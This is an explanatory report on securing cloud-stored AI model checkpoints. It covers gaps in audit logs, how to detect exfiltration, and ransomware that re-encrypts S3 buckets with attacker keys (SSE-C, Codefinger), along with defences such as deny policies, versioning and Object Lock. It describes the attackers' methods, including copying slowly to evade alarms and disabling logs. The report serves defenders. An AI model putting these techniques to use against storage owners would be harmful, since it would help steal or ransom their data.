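In 2023, Google's Data Access logs made it hard to distinguish theft from ordinary use. Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud intrusions, found that the logs recorded the same event, storage.objects.get, whether someone read a file, downloaded it, copied it to an outside location or viewed only its metadata, such as its creation date (Marinov, 2023, *Security Advisory*).

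In the attack Marinov describes, an intruder takes over an identity in the victim's organization, gives it permission to write to a bucket in the intruder's own organization, and copies the files there. The victim's log shows only more reads, and the log of a busy bucket may already contain thousands or millions of them.

The important difference between the two logs was that Amazon's identified copies and Google's did not. The advisory's Amazon examples use CopyObject for copying, but GetObject for viewing metadata, downloading and reading. These examples contradict Marinov, who says that Amazon, unlike Google, gives each kind of access its own event name. No storage service can reliably separate reading from downloading, because it sends the same data either way and can't detect whether the recipient saves it.

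Google told Mitiga that its logging could be better for investigating thefts that involve more than one organization, but that it didn't consider this a vulnerability. On March 1, 2023, a spokesperson said in Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace* that there was "no exfiltration risk" and that Google was examining the gap in its logs.

Mitiga complained that the logging gap left victims unable to tell afterwards what an intruder had taken. That problem exists even though the gap isn't a vulnerability. Google was right that it didn't give an intruder access to any files, since the intruder first had to take over an identity with permission to read them.

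Google has since closed part of the gap. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, when someone copies an object, the log entry for the read includes a destination field with the name of the receiving bucket. Google doesn't say when it added the field. A copy also creates a log entry for the write, but each project's logs cover only its own resources. If the intruder owns the receiving bucket, that entry should go to the intruder's project, so the victim needs the destination field to see where the data went.

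The field doesn't help if the intruder downloads the files directly to a computer. Google also still logs object reads and metadata reads in the same category. For such cases, Marinov recommends looking for reads at unusual times, from unusual identities or addresses, or in unusual numbers. To prevent the theft, Google suggests VPC Service Controls, which let a customer set a boundary around its cloud resources and restrict communication across it.

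### What Google's audit logs still leave out

Google Cloud lists three gaps in its audit logs. The logs don't record access to public objects or changes made by lifecycle policies. If an intruder sets a policy that deletes every checkpoint, the log should show the new policy but not the deletions. When a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's web console, Google removes the user's email address and IP address from the log entry.

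Google suggests using separate logs, called usage logs, in these cases. For most other purposes, Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends audit logs, which arrive within seconds and are easier to work with.

An investigator can also miss entries that do exist. Google's ordinary Logs Viewer role doesn't include access to Data Access logs in their default location, so an investigator with only this role could search for downloads and find none, even with logging on. Viewing those logs requires the Private Logs Viewer role.

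Labs can make signed URLs easier to trace by labeling them. Google Cloud allows up to four custom entries per request, such as a customer number or the reason for the access, and copies them into the audit log. If the lab adds a partner's number to a link before signing it, the log entry for each download through that link will include the number. As with a list of Azure token hashes, this identifies the intended recipient, who may have passed the link on.

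### CloudTrail and server access logs

Amazon's two logs overlap, but CloudTrail records more detail about the caller, while server access logs record more about the transfer. This table draws mainly on a comparison by AWS.

| | CloudTrail data events | Server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | User or role, how they obtained the role, and whether they used a second proof of identity | User or role |
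| Bytes sent | For some operations, including downloads | Yes |
| Typical delay | Five minutes | A few hours |
| Requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Deletions by a lifecycle policy | No | Yes |
| Built-in check for altered log files | Yes | No |

CloudTrail is the better place to start looking for whoever copied a checkpoint. Several people or programs may share a role, but AWS explains that CloudTrail records details of each session. It also records both the caller's account and the bucket owner's, so an investigator can search for reads from outside accounts. For a presigned URL, the recorded identity should be the signer's, because the link uses the signer's credentials.

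Server access logs can help identify requests made with a presigned URL. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* describes a field that shows whether the caller's signature was in the URL, as it is in a presigned URL, or in a header. Another field gives the AWS region the request came from. It is blank for addresses outside AWS, but also for some private connections, so a blank doesn't prove that the data left AWS's network.

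The main weakness of server access logs is that they may be incomplete. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that records are rarely lost, but that the logs are not meant to be a complete account of requests. Amazon may also miss some requests in the first hour after a customer turns the logs on. An investigator can therefore use the logs to show that somebody downloaded a file, but can't safely conclude from a missing entry that nobody did.

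Sending server access logs to CloudWatch makes them easier to search, but AWS gives the same delay of a few hours either way. An alarm based on these logs could therefore go off after a thief has finished.

CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials, though AWS says it includes requests from callers with valid credentials but no permission. It also includes anonymous requests, so an Amazon customer who accidentally makes a checkpoint public can find the IP addresses that downloaded it, which Google's audit logs would not show.

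### What GuardDuty detects

GuardDuty is Amazon's service for detecting suspicious activity in a customer's account. Its S3 Protection feature analyzes data events, including reads, writes, listings and deletions. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*, customers can use the feature without turning on data event logging in CloudTrail. They do have to enable GuardDuty, which turns on S3 Protection by default when they first use it in a region. After a 30-day trial, they have to pay for it.

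GuardDuty uses machine learning to compare each identity's requests with its usual behavior. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists the requester, location, operation, bucket and number of requests among the factors considered. If an identity reads data in an unusual way, GuardDuty can issue a high-severity warning called Exfiltration:S3/AnomalousBehavior. Other warnings cover unusual writes and deletions, requests from addresses known for malicious activity, and requests through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses.

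AWS's list of factors doesn't include the number of bytes. An intruder who downloads a 5 TB checkpoint in whole files might make only 1,000 requests, while one who fetches it in 64 MB pieces would make about 78,000. The smaller number would stand out less, although an unfamiliar location could still trigger a warning.

GuardDuty doesn't analyze anonymous requests for public objects, so it won't warn about strangers downloading a checkpoint from a public bucket. It also monitors only the regions where the customer has enabled it, so a lab that keeps backup checkpoints in a second region has to enable it there too.

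GuardDuty can alert the lab that an identity behaved unusually, but the lab still needs its own CloudTrail trail to find out exactly which files that identity read, including any reads that GuardDuty didn't flag.

### Detecting the theft of a 5 TB checkpoint

A lab might train a model on 256 machines that all use the same role. After a hardware failure, each machine would read its share of the last checkpoint, about 20 GB, in 305 requests of 64 MB. An intruder who stole a credential for that role could download the whole checkpoint to one computer at a network address the lab had never seen. At one gigabit per second, this would take about 11 hours.

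The role reads 5 TB in about 78,000 requests in both a restart and the theft, so an alarm based only on the role's total would not distinguish them. A restart sends 20 GB to each of 256 familiar addresses, while the theft sends all 5 TB to one new address.

| Record | Restart | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Azure resource logs | The job's identity, with about 20 GB going to each usual address | The same identity, with 5 TB going to one new address |
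| Google Data Access logs | The job's identity, with about 305 reads from each usual address | The same identity, with about 78,000 reads from one new address |
| CloudTrail data events | The role and its sessions, usual addresses and bytes sent | The role and the stolen session, one new address and bytes sent |
| S3 server access logs | The role, usual addresses and bytes sent | The role, one new address and bytes sent, but hours later and possibly incomplete |
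| GuardDuty | Probably no warning | Probably a warning about unusual behavior |

If the intruder used a SAS token instead, Azure would show the token's hash in place of the job's identity.

The lab could set an alarm for any new address that receives more than 100 GB in an hour. The intruder would reach that limit after about 13 minutes. If CloudTrail delivers the events five minutes later and the alarm takes another two, the lab can cut off access after 20 minutes, when the intruder has 150 GB, or 3% of the checkpoint. With server access logs that arrive three hours late, the intruder would have about 1.5 TB. On a connection ten times as fast, the whole download would take only 67 minutes and finish before those logs arrived.

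Ordinary work can also trigger this alarm. A replacement cloud machine often has a new address, though one such machine reading 20 GB would stay below the limit. Moving to a new cluster could put all the traffic behind one unfamiliar address. A new backup job or a team testing the finished model might also read a whole checkpoint for the first time. The lab can reduce these false alarms by approving address ranges in advance and checking alerts against its planned work.

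An intruder could stay below the limit by copying slowly. At 90 GB an hour, copying 5 TB would take about 56 hours, so the lab should also set a daily limit. Neither limit would catch an intruder working from one of the training machines, because that machine's address is familiar.

The alarm could also miss a direct copy between two buckets, because the data never goes to the intruder's own address. To catch these copies, the lab can look for CopyObject events on Amazon and unfamiliar names in the destination field on Google.

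### Protecting the logs

Intruders sometimes turn off logging or damage existing logs to hide what they did. A lab should therefore keep its logs where someone who has taken over the training account can't change them.

AWS suggests storing CloudTrail logs in a separate account and restricting access to the bucket that holds them. It also recommends Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a version of a file for a fixed period. In the stricter Compliance mode, not even an administrator can remove this protection early. CloudTrail's file validation can show whether anyone has altered a log file.

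Server access logs are harder to separate from the account they cover. If they go directly to a bucket, AWS requires that bucket to be in the same account and region as the bucket being logged. To keep them in another account, a lab has to use the newer, paid CloudWatch option. On Google, a lab can send copies of the audit logs from all its projects to one central destination.

Keeping logs in a separate account protects existing entries, but an intruder may still be able to stop new ones, so the lab also needs an immediate alert when anyone changes or stops a trail, edits an Azure diagnostic setting or adds a Google logging exemption. GuardDuty warns when someone turns off server access logs, but AWS rates this warning low severity by default, so a team that reads only high-severity warnings would miss it. GuardDuty should keep monitoring if someone stops the customer's trail, because it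 doesn't depend on that trail.

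## How ransomware re-encrypts buckets with the attacker's key

Ransomware on an office network is usually a program that encrypts the files on each computer, but an intruder in a cloud account can use the storage service's built-in encryption instead. Amazon S3's SSE-C feature encrypts an object with whatever key the caller sends. Until Amazon restricted the feature in April 2026, anyone who could read and write the checkpoints in a typical bucket could lock the owner out by re-encrypting them with a key the owner didn't have.

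### Who holds the encryption key

S3 encrypts each object as it writes it to disk and decrypts it when somebody with permission requests it. This protects the data if someone steals a disk from the data center, but not if they steal a credential with that permission, because S3 then decrypts the object for them too.

By default, Amazon manages the encryption keys itself, which is called SSE-S3. AWS says it has applied at least this level of encryption to every new upload since January 5, 2023, at no extra charge. Customers who want more control can choose SSE-KMS, which uses a key in Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS). They decide who may use that key, so a caller needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the object.

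With SSE-C, the caller keeps the encryption key. AWS's *Specifying server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* explains that the caller sends a 256-bit key with the upload. S3 encrypts the data with that key using AES-256, then removes the key from memory. Anyone reading the object later must send the same key.

| Kind | Who keeps the key | What a caller needs to read an object | If somebody deletes or loses the key |
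|---|---|---|---|
| SSE-S3 | Amazon | Permission to read it | Amazon manages this risk |
| SSE-KMS | Usually Amazon's key service, under the customer's rules | Permission to read it and to use the key | Deletion normally takes at least seven days, and the customer can cancel it |
| SSE-C | The caller | Permission to read it, and the key itself | Nobody can read the object |

Amazon introduced SSE-C in 2014. It was then Amazon's only way to encrypt stored data with a key the customer controlled, according to Mogull (2026) in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector*. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, has never come across a customer using it. SSE-C is awkward because every program that reads the data needs the key, and Amazon's other services can't open the files on their own.

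A customer can't make SSE-C the default for a bucket. It applies only to uploads and copies that specify it, so an intruder has to rewrite each object they want to lock.

### What Amazon keeps instead of the key

S3 has to recognize the right key when a caller sends it again. For this it stores a salted HMAC, a short value that it computes from the key and some random data. AWS doesn't publish the exact formula, but a check of this kind works as follows:

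t = HMAC(r, K)

K is the caller's key, r is the random data (the salt) and t is the stored result. When a later request supplies a key K′, S3 computes HMAC(r, K′) and compares it with t. If they match, S3 uses K′ to decrypt the object.

Nobody knows a practical way to compute K from t. Investigators would have to guess keys until one matched, and a randomly generated 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 2 × 10<sup>51</sup> years on average. If the attacker instead derived the key from a short password, investigators could test likely passwords, as criminals do to recover easily guessed passwords from similar stored values.

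The stored value also contains none of the object's data, so it can't decrypt anything. Amazon can therefore check whether a key is correct but can't supply the correct one, even if the owner proves that the files are theirs.

SentinelOne's *Cloud Ransomware Developments* describes a different design, in which the caller's key encrypts a second key that Amazon uses to encrypt the data. AWS's guide does not describe a second key. The victim is locked out in either design, but SentinelOne's version implies that an attacker could re-encrypt a file by changing only the small second key. In the attacks that AWS observed, the attackers overwrote whole objects.

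### The Codefinger campaign

Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, warned its customers before it told the public. Its *AWS S3 Encryption Ransomware Threat Bulletin* (2024), dated December 18, reported two victims in the previous two weeks. Halcyon planned to wait about a week before telling the public, because public warnings can teach the technique to other criminals. Its public report, *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), appeared on January 13, called the attacker Codefinger and still counted two victims.

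Codefinger used publicly leaked or stolen Amazon access keys, looking for ones with permission to read and write objects. It generated an encryption key on its own computer and had S3 encrypt the victim's files with that key. It then scheduled the files for deletion within seven days and left a ransom note in each affected directory.

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin payment address and an ID that linked the victim to the encryption key. In it, the attacker warned that any change to the files or to account permissions would end the negotiations. A victim who obeyed would leave the stolen access key working, although disabling it is one of the first things a victim should do.

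According to Halcyon, both victims were software developers that had built their systems on AWS, and neither was a Halcyon customer. Halcyon didn't know where Codefinger was based or whom it usually attacked. In its report, Halcyon didn't say how much data the victims lost or whether they paid.

Codefinger used access keys that permitted its requests to S3 and didn't exploit any flaw in Amazon's software. Azure likewise allowed the access granted by the token that Microsoft's researchers published.

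The whole attack requires permission to read and write objects and permission to change the bucket's lifecycle policy, which the attacker needs to schedule the deletion. In *Emulating AWS S3 SSE-C Ransom for Threat Detection*, DeJesus recreated the attack in a test account for the security company Elastic and gave the simulated intruder both permissions. DeJesus notes that Halcyon doesn't specify which permissions the real intruder used.

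A lab that gives each program only the permissions it needs would let a training job read and write checkpoints but not change the bucket's lifecycle policy. An intruder who stole the job's credential could then re-encrypt every checkpoint in the bucket but couldn't use the lifecycle policy to schedule their deletion. If the job was also allowed to delete old checkpoints, the intruder could threaten to delete the files directly.

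The seven-day limit puts pressure on the victim, but the deletion destroys little that the victim can still use. In a bucket without versioning, the encrypted copy has already replaced the readable original, and the scheduled deletion removes only that copy, which is unreadable without the attacker's key. The owner can cancel the deletion by removing the lifecycle rule, but the files stay encrypted. According to AWS's *Expiring objects*, a change to the rule can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

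### What Amazon observed

AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes the same kind of attack. The company's incident response team and automated monitoring detected an increase in encryption with SSE-C. AWS found that malicious actors with valid customer credentials were sending large numbers of CopyObject requests, which overwrote objects with copies encrypted under a new key. The article doesn't name Codefinger or give the number of groups involved.

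CopyObject copies an object within S3, so an intruder can use it to replace a file with an encrypted copy without downloading the file. Mogull and DeJesus describe a slower method, in which the intruder downloads each file and uploads it again. Halcyon's description fits either method.

With the slower method, downloading a 5 TB checkpoint at one gigabit per second would take about 11 hours, plus the time to upload it again. Copying inside Amazon doesn't depend on the intruder's connection and wouldn't set off an alarm for large downloads.

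AWS says it added automatic defenses that stopped a "high percentage" of attempts without any action by customers. It doesn't give the percentage, the number of attempts or the number of victims, so the number of successful attacks is unknown. AWS also admits that it can't reliably tell malicious use of valid credentials from ordinary use.

### How many victims there have been

The largest number in press coverage counts access keys. In April 2025, Hackread's *Mass Ransomware Campaign Hits S3 Buckets Using Stolen AWS Keys* covered an investigation by the news site Cybernews, in which researchers found a database of more than 158 million records of Amazon secret keys. Removing duplicates left 1,229 complete pairs of a key and its identifier.

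SC Media's *Massive AWS access key database leveraged in ransomware campaign* adds that the owners had already replaced most of those keys. With some of the keys that still worked, the researchers found encrypted buckets with ransom notes demanding 0.3 bitcoin, then worth about $25,000. Neither article gives the number of encrypted buckets, so 1,229 is not a count of victims.

The attacker behind those notes is unknown. The method matched the one Halcyon had described, but by then it had been public for three months, so the notes may have come from Codefinger or from an imitator. Each affected bucket had its own note and Bitcoin address, which suggested to the researchers that the attacker had automated the work.

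Some of the affected accounts were still running normally, and the researchers thought their owners might not know about the attack. This is plausible for stored models. Server-side encryption covers an object's data but not its name or other metadata, so a list of the bucket's files would look much the same. A large training run restarts often and would soon fail to load a checkpoint, but an archived checkpoint from a finished project could stay encrypted for months before anybody tried to open it.

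Amazon is best placed to know how many of these attacks took place in 2025 and 2026, but it hasn't published a total, and no one else appears to have. Mogull wrote in January 2026 that this was "not a widespread or common attack technique". Two confirmed victims and an unstated number of buckets are consistent with that, but victims who pay quietly don't appear in any public count.

### Whether victims can recover without paying

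Halcyon reports that recovery is impossible without the attacker's key. This is true of the encrypted copy, but the owner may have another copy.

If the bucket has versioning on, the owner can restore an object's original version, as AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* explains. The attacker's key doesn't affect that version, because each version can have its own key, according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)*.

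Halcyon's report doesn't mention versioning. Ten days after the report appeared, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) warned more accurately that the data would be inaccessible unless the victim paid or had versioning on.

Versioning is off by default, according to AWS, so many owners don't have this protection. An intruder with enough permissions can also delete the older versions. In his account of the campaign, Mogull says the attacker did this, probably with a lifecycle policy. Halcyon doesn't report the deletion, and nothing public shows whether either victim had versioning on.

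AI developers may have copies elsewhere, such as a recent checkpoint on the training machines' own disks, the weights on the computers that run the model, or a backup in another account.

Paying doesn't guarantee recovery either. Amazon keeps no record of which key opens which object, so the victim depends on the criminal's records. The criminal might lose the key or give the victim the wrong one.

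### What the attack leaves in the logs

Amazon's default logs would record only one of the main steps in the Codefinger attack: the new deletion rule, which is a management event.

| Step | CloudTrail by default | CloudTrail with data events |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files | No record | GetObject, if the intruder downloads them |
| Rewriting them under the attacker's key | No record | PutObject or CopyObject, marked as SSE-C |
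| Scheduling the deletion | PutBucketLifecycle | PutBucketLifecycle |
| Uploading the ransom note | No record | PutObject |
| Deletion when the rule takes effect | No record | No record |

The PutBucketLifecycle entry shows which identity changed the rule and when, so the owner can find the stolen access key and disable it, but it doesn't list the objects the intruder rewrote. An intruder who didn't schedule the objects for deletion might leave no trace of the encryption in the default logs.

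S3's server access logs can record the deletions themselves, according to AWS, if the owner turned them on in time.

Data events record much more. Elastic's *Unusual AWS S3 Object Encryption with SSE-C*, a detection rule for CloudTrail logs, lists the details available to an investigator: the user or role, the access key, the network address, the bucket, the object and the use of SSE-C. A forensic investigator needs these details to find the credential and list the damaged files. Halcyon wrote that the logged HMAC is insufficient for recovery or forensic analysis. It is right about recovery, but forensic analysis can use the rest of the log entry.

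Elastic's rule raises an alert when a user applies SSE-C to a bucket for the first time. This suits most companies because few of them use SSE-C. The query DeJesus first published covered only PutObject, so it would have missed the CopyObject pattern AWS observed. The current rule covers both operations.

An alert may limit the damage without preventing it, because S3 can copy many objects in the roughly five minutes before CloudTrail delivers the events.

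GuardDuty can also warn of possible ransomware that uses SSE-C, according to AWS. An owner with neither GuardDuty nor data events can still use S3 Inventory, which lists a bucket's contents, to find out how far the attack went. The list can show how each object is encrypted, but not who encrypted it.

### Other attacks on Amazon storage

Attackers can extort a bucket's owner without encrypting anything. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion by Bling Libra, its name for the group behind ShinyHunters. Bling Libra found Amazon credentials in public repositories, looked through the victim's buckets, deleted data and then tried to extort the victim. According to Unit 42, the credentials' limited permissions reduced the damage.

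Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* considers theft followed by deletion one of the likelier attacks, because it takes only two steps and Amazon can't restore the data. This attack is also worse than the Codefinger method for a company with a confidential model, because the criminal can still publish the stolen weights after the company restores its files from a backup.

Researchers showed in 2019 that an attacker could also misuse SSE-KMS by encrypting the victim's files with a managed key from the attacker's own Amazon account. Trend Micro thinks criminals are unlikely to do this, because they would have to wait at least seven days to delete the key, and Amazon might recover it. SSE-C has no such delay, since Amazon never stores the key.

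Trend Micro describes two other methods that would avoid the delay. KMS lets customers import a key they generated or use one that stays outside Amazon. An attacker could make either kind of key unavailable to both Amazon and the victim. Blocking SSE-C doesn't block these methods, though Trend Micro hadn't seen criminals use them by November 2025.

### Attacks on Azure storage

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the best-documented case on Azure, an attack on a large company with several subsidiaries. Storm-0501 took over an administrator account that lacked multifactor authentication. It copied the company's data out of Azure, deleted as many storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups as it could, and also tried to encrypt data. It then used an employee's account to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

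Some deletions failed because the company had put locks or immutability policies on its storage. Storm-0501 removed many of these protections and continued deleting data. Where it couldn't remove them, it created a key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service, encrypted the remaining data with it and then deleted the key.

The encryption failed as a ransom technique because Azure keeps deleted keys of this kind for 90 days by default, which lets the owner restore the key and read the data. With SSE-C, the owner has no deleted key to restore.

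Microsoft's account of the attack leaves the encryption step unclear. Datadog Security Labs' *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026) notes that encryption scopes, the Azure feature Storm-0501 used, don't change files already in storage. The group would have had to rewrite the files under the new key. Yet Microsoft says the group turned to encryption for data still protected by immutability policies, which are supposed to prevent overwriting. Perhaps the affected accounts also held unprotected files, but Microsoft doesn't say so.

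In an earlier case, which Datadog attributes to a 2023 report by the security company Sophos, the BlackCat gang downloaded files from Azure in bulk, encrypted them with its own software and uploaded them over the originals. It used almost none of Azure's own encryption. This approach requires only permission to read and write, so a stolen account key would have been enough. It could work on any storage service, even one without a feature like SSE-C.

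### Customer-supplied keys outside Amazon

Azure's closest equivalent to SSE-C is customer-provided keys. As of June 2026, Datadog had found no public report of criminals using them for ransom. Such an attack would be harder for the victim to investigate than on Amazon, because Azure's resource logs record the upload but not the use of a customer-provided key, so a malicious rewrite looks like any other write. The logs also don't record when a write uses an encryption scope. Datadog has reported both gaps to Microsoft.

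Datadog also describes how an intruder with control of an Azure account's settings could switch the whole account to a managed key of their own. This would take one settings change instead of thousands of uploads, and the activity log would record it. Datadog knew of no public report of this attack either. It also explains how an attacker might get around Azure's protection for deleted keys, which Storm-0501 failed to do.

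Google Cloud Storage accepts customer-supplied encryption keys in much the same way as S3 and keeps only a hash of each one. No public report appears to describe a ransom attack that used this feature. Smaller providers that imitate Amazon's interface may offer it too. For example, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, supports SSE-C in its storage service, and *Use server-side encryption with customer keys (SSE-C)* warns that CoreWeave doesn't store the keys. Amazon's change of default in April 2026 doesn't protect checkpoints stored with CoreWeave.

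| Method | Cloud | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting files with SSE-C | Amazon | Observed: Codefinger, AWS's own monitoring and the notes found in 2025 |
| Deletion and extortion, with or without theft | Amazon and Azure | Observed: Bling Libra and Storm-0501 |
| Encrypting files outside the cloud and uploading them again | Azure | Observed: BlackCat |
| Encrypting with a new managed key, then deleting the key | Azure | Observed: Storm-0501, but the key was recoverable |
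| Managed key in the attacker's account | Amazon | Demonstration |
| Imported or external managed key | Amazon | Described by researchers; no known attack |
| Customer-provided key | Azure | Described by researchers; no known attack |
| Putting the whole account under the attacker's key | Azure | Described by researchers; no known attack |
| Customer-supplied key | Google | Possible in principle; no known attack |

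## Preventing re-encryption and recovering from it

In April 2026, Amazon turned off SSE-C, the feature Codefinger used to lock out its victims, in all new buckets in most regions and in many existing buckets. An intruder with a stolen credential may still be able to turn it back on, delete the files or encrypt them in some other way, so owners also need to limit what each credential can do and keep copies that an intruder can't destroy with a stolen credential.

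### Amazon's change of default

On November 19, 2025, Amazon introduced a bucket-level setting that lets customers block SSE-C (AWS, *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types*, 2025). It announced on April 6, 2026 that it was applying the block by default (AWS, *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice*, 2026), and finished the rollout in 37 regions that month.

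The default covers every new general purpose bucket, S3's ordinary kind. Amazon also blocked SSE-C on existing buckets in accounts that held no SSE-C objects. S3 refuses any request to upload or copy a file into a blocked bucket with SSE-C and returns an HTTP 403 "access denied" error. An intruder who tries Codefinger's method therefore leaves the original file unchanged.

Blocking SSE-C affects only new writes. According to AWS's *Blocking or unblocking SSE-C for a general purpose bucket*, anyone with the right key and permission can still read objects that were already encrypted, so an earlier victim who recovers the key can still use it.

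### What the change leaves open

AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* lists two exceptions. New buckets in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions still allow SSE-C by default, and AWS doesn't give a reason. AWS also left existing buckets unchanged in any account that held at least one SSE-C object, presumably to avoid breaking programs that use the feature.

The second exception may have left some earlier victims unprotected. A Codefinger-style attack leaves SSE-C objects in the account, and AWS doesn't mention treating them differently from objects the owner encrypted. If a victim never noticed the attack, AWS would have left the account's other buckets open to the same method.

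Owners can check each bucket's encryption settings to see whether it blocks SSE-C. An S3 Inventory report can show which objects already use SSE-C. Any that the owner doesn't recognize may be evidence of an attack.

Anyone with the s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration permission can re-enable SSE-C on a bucket. Programs that only read and write files don't need this permission, but an administrator's credential probably includes it.

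The block also doesn't prevent deletion or stop an intruder who encrypts files outside the cloud and uploads them again, as BlackCat did on Azure. S3 has no way to detect that the owner can't read the contents of an ordinary upload.

### Watching for changes to encryption settings

An intruder who wants to use SSE-C in a bucket that blocks it must first change the bucket's encryption settings. AWS treats this change as a management event, so it should appear in CloudTrail's default logs, unlike the rewriting of the objects.

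The entry is named PutBucketEncryption. AWS explains that customers can respond to it with a rule in EventBridge, a service that starts an action when a chosen event occurs. Legitimate changes create the same event, so the alert should check whether the new settings allow SSE-C. Checkpoint buckets seldom need new encryption settings, so false alarms should be rare.

The alert won't stop the attack by itself, because the intruder can start rewriting files as soon as the new setting takes effect. It also won't reveal failed attempts to use SSE-C. A refused upload is a data event, so a lab that logs only management events will have no record of it.

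### An organization-wide deny policy

A deny policy can keep SSE-C blocked even after someone changes a bucket's encryption settings. AWS published two versions, one for a single bucket and one for every bucket in an organization. Both deny any write that specifies a customer-provided key, whoever sends it.

The single-bucket version of the rule is part of the bucket's policy, so an intruder who can edit that policy can remove the rule. The organization-wide version is a resource control policy, which limits the permissions available on resources across many accounts. According to AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events*, an account's administrator can't override this kind of policy.

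An intruder who gains administrator access to a lab's training account could allow SSE-C on the checkpoint bucket, but the organization's policy would still block SSE-C writes. To remove that policy, the intruder would also need permission to edit the organization's policies, which the lab should give only to a few people outside the training account.

The organization-wide policy also covers existing buckets that Amazon left unchanged in April. If an application needs SSE-C, the lab can exempt that application's bucket.

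### Why short-lived credentials come first

AWS's first recommendation against these attacks is to replace long-lived access keys with temporary credentials. It blames stolen long-lived keys for these and many other security incidents, and calls avoiding such keys the most valuable precaution a customer can take. Blocking SSE-C prevents only one use of a stolen key, but an intruder without the key couldn't read, delete or encrypt anything.

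Codefinger relied on leaked or stolen keys, and GitGuardian's retests showed that leaked credentials often keep working for years. A temporary credential left in an old code repository would have expired long ago.

Programs on Amazon's machines can get temporary credentials through a role, so nobody has to store a key in a script. A lab that trains on its own cluster can use IAM Roles Anywhere, which gives outside machines the same kind of credential. Developers can get temporary credentials by signing in through IAM Identity Center with a second proof of identity.

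Temporary credentials give less protection against an intruder who is already on a training machine, because the intruder can use the current credential until it expires and may be able to obtain the next one. Copying within S3 is fast, so an intruder could damage many checkpoints in even one hour. The lab therefore also has to restrict what the training job's role can do.

### Dividing rights for a training job

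A training job needs to read old checkpoints and write new ones. It doesn't need to change bucket settings, and it doesn't need to delete anything if a lifecycle rule removes old checkpoints.

| Permission | What it allows | Give it to the training job? |
|---|---|---|
| s3:GetObject | Reading a checkpoint | Yes |
| s3:PutObject | Writing a checkpoint | Yes, but only under new names |
| s3:DeleteObject | Deleting an object, or hiding it if versioning is on | No |
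| s3:DeleteObjectVersion | Permanently deleting a stored version | No |
| s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration | Scheduling deletions | No |
| s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration | Allowing SSE-C again | No |
| s3:PutBucketPolicy | Removing the bucket's own deny rules | No |
| s3:BypassGovernanceRetention | Overriding the weaker kind of Object Lock | No |

Ordinary write permission lets a job replace existing files. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* describes how to prevent this. The bucket's policy accepts only uploads that include the condition If-None-Match, under which S3 stores a file only if no existing object has the same name. For a large file sent in parts, S3 checks this when the job finishes the upload.

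This restriction stops more attacks than blocking SSE-C does. An intruder with the job's credential couldn't overwrite an existing checkpoint with altered weights or an encrypted copy, whichever encryption method they used. They could still add unwanted files under new names and read everything the job can read.

AWS's page on enforcing the condition says that S3 doesn't support copying into a bucket with such a policy, but other AWS documentation describes using the same condition for copies. Either way, an intruder couldn't use a copy to replace an existing checkpoint.

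The lab should write the restriction as a deny rule. One of AWS's examples instead grants permission for conditional uploads, so a broader permission elsewhere could still let the job overwrite files. The job also has to give each checkpoint a new name, for example by including the training step. If it keeps a small file that points to the latest checkpoint, it has to store that file where the rule doesn't apply.

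### Versioning

If an intruder re-encrypts a checkpoint in a bucket with versioning, the original remains as an older version. The owner can copy it to a clean bucket, compare its hash with one stored elsewhere and resume training.

An intruder with s3:DeleteObjectVersion can defeat versioning by permanently deleting the original versions, and one with s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration can set a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete them. If the training job has neither permission, an intruder who steals its credential can damage only the current version.

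Each version costs as much to store as a separate file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 FAQs*. S3 saves each version in full, so two versions of a 5 TB checkpoint take up 10 TB.

### Object Lock

Object Lock can protect checkpoints as well as logs, but only in buckets with versioning. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In one, governance mode, a user with the s3:BypassGovernanceRetention permission can remove the lock, and can delete the locked version if they also have permission to delete versions. Amazon's web console requests this bypass by default, so an administrator with both permissions can delete a locked version there without explicitly requesting the bypass.

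In compliance mode, not even the account's root user can delete a locked object version or shorten its lock. The only way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account, so the lab should keep that power away from anyone who works on training. These restrictions matter because attackers may remove any locks they can, as Storm-0501 did to many of its victim's locks on Azure before deleting the data.

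Object Lock doesn't stop an intruder from uploading an encrypted copy as a new version of a locked checkpoint. A program that requests the checkpoint by name would then get the encrypted version. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, but it only hides the locked version behind a marker. The owner can recover the original in both cases.

A lab can set a default lock for all new objects in a bucket. Anyone with the s3:PutObjectRetention permission can override the default when they upload a file, so the training job shouldn't have it. In compliance mode, a lab that accidentally locks a 5 TB checkpoint for ten years has to keep paying to store it. AWS lets owners set a maximum lock period in the bucket's policy.

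### Locks that start with an event

Since September 2026, S3 owners have been able to set how long a lock lasts without deciding in advance when that period begins. AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) describes a hold that protects an object until someone releases it. S3 then keeps the object locked for a further period the owner chose in advance.

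AWS suggests a further 30 days as protection against ransomware. To destroy a file, an intruder would have to release the hold and wait 30 days, which gives the owner time to notice and restore the file or set a new hold. The owner can also give the permissions to release holds and to delete versions to different people. This works reliably only in compliance mode, because in governance mode someone with the bypass permission could do both at once.

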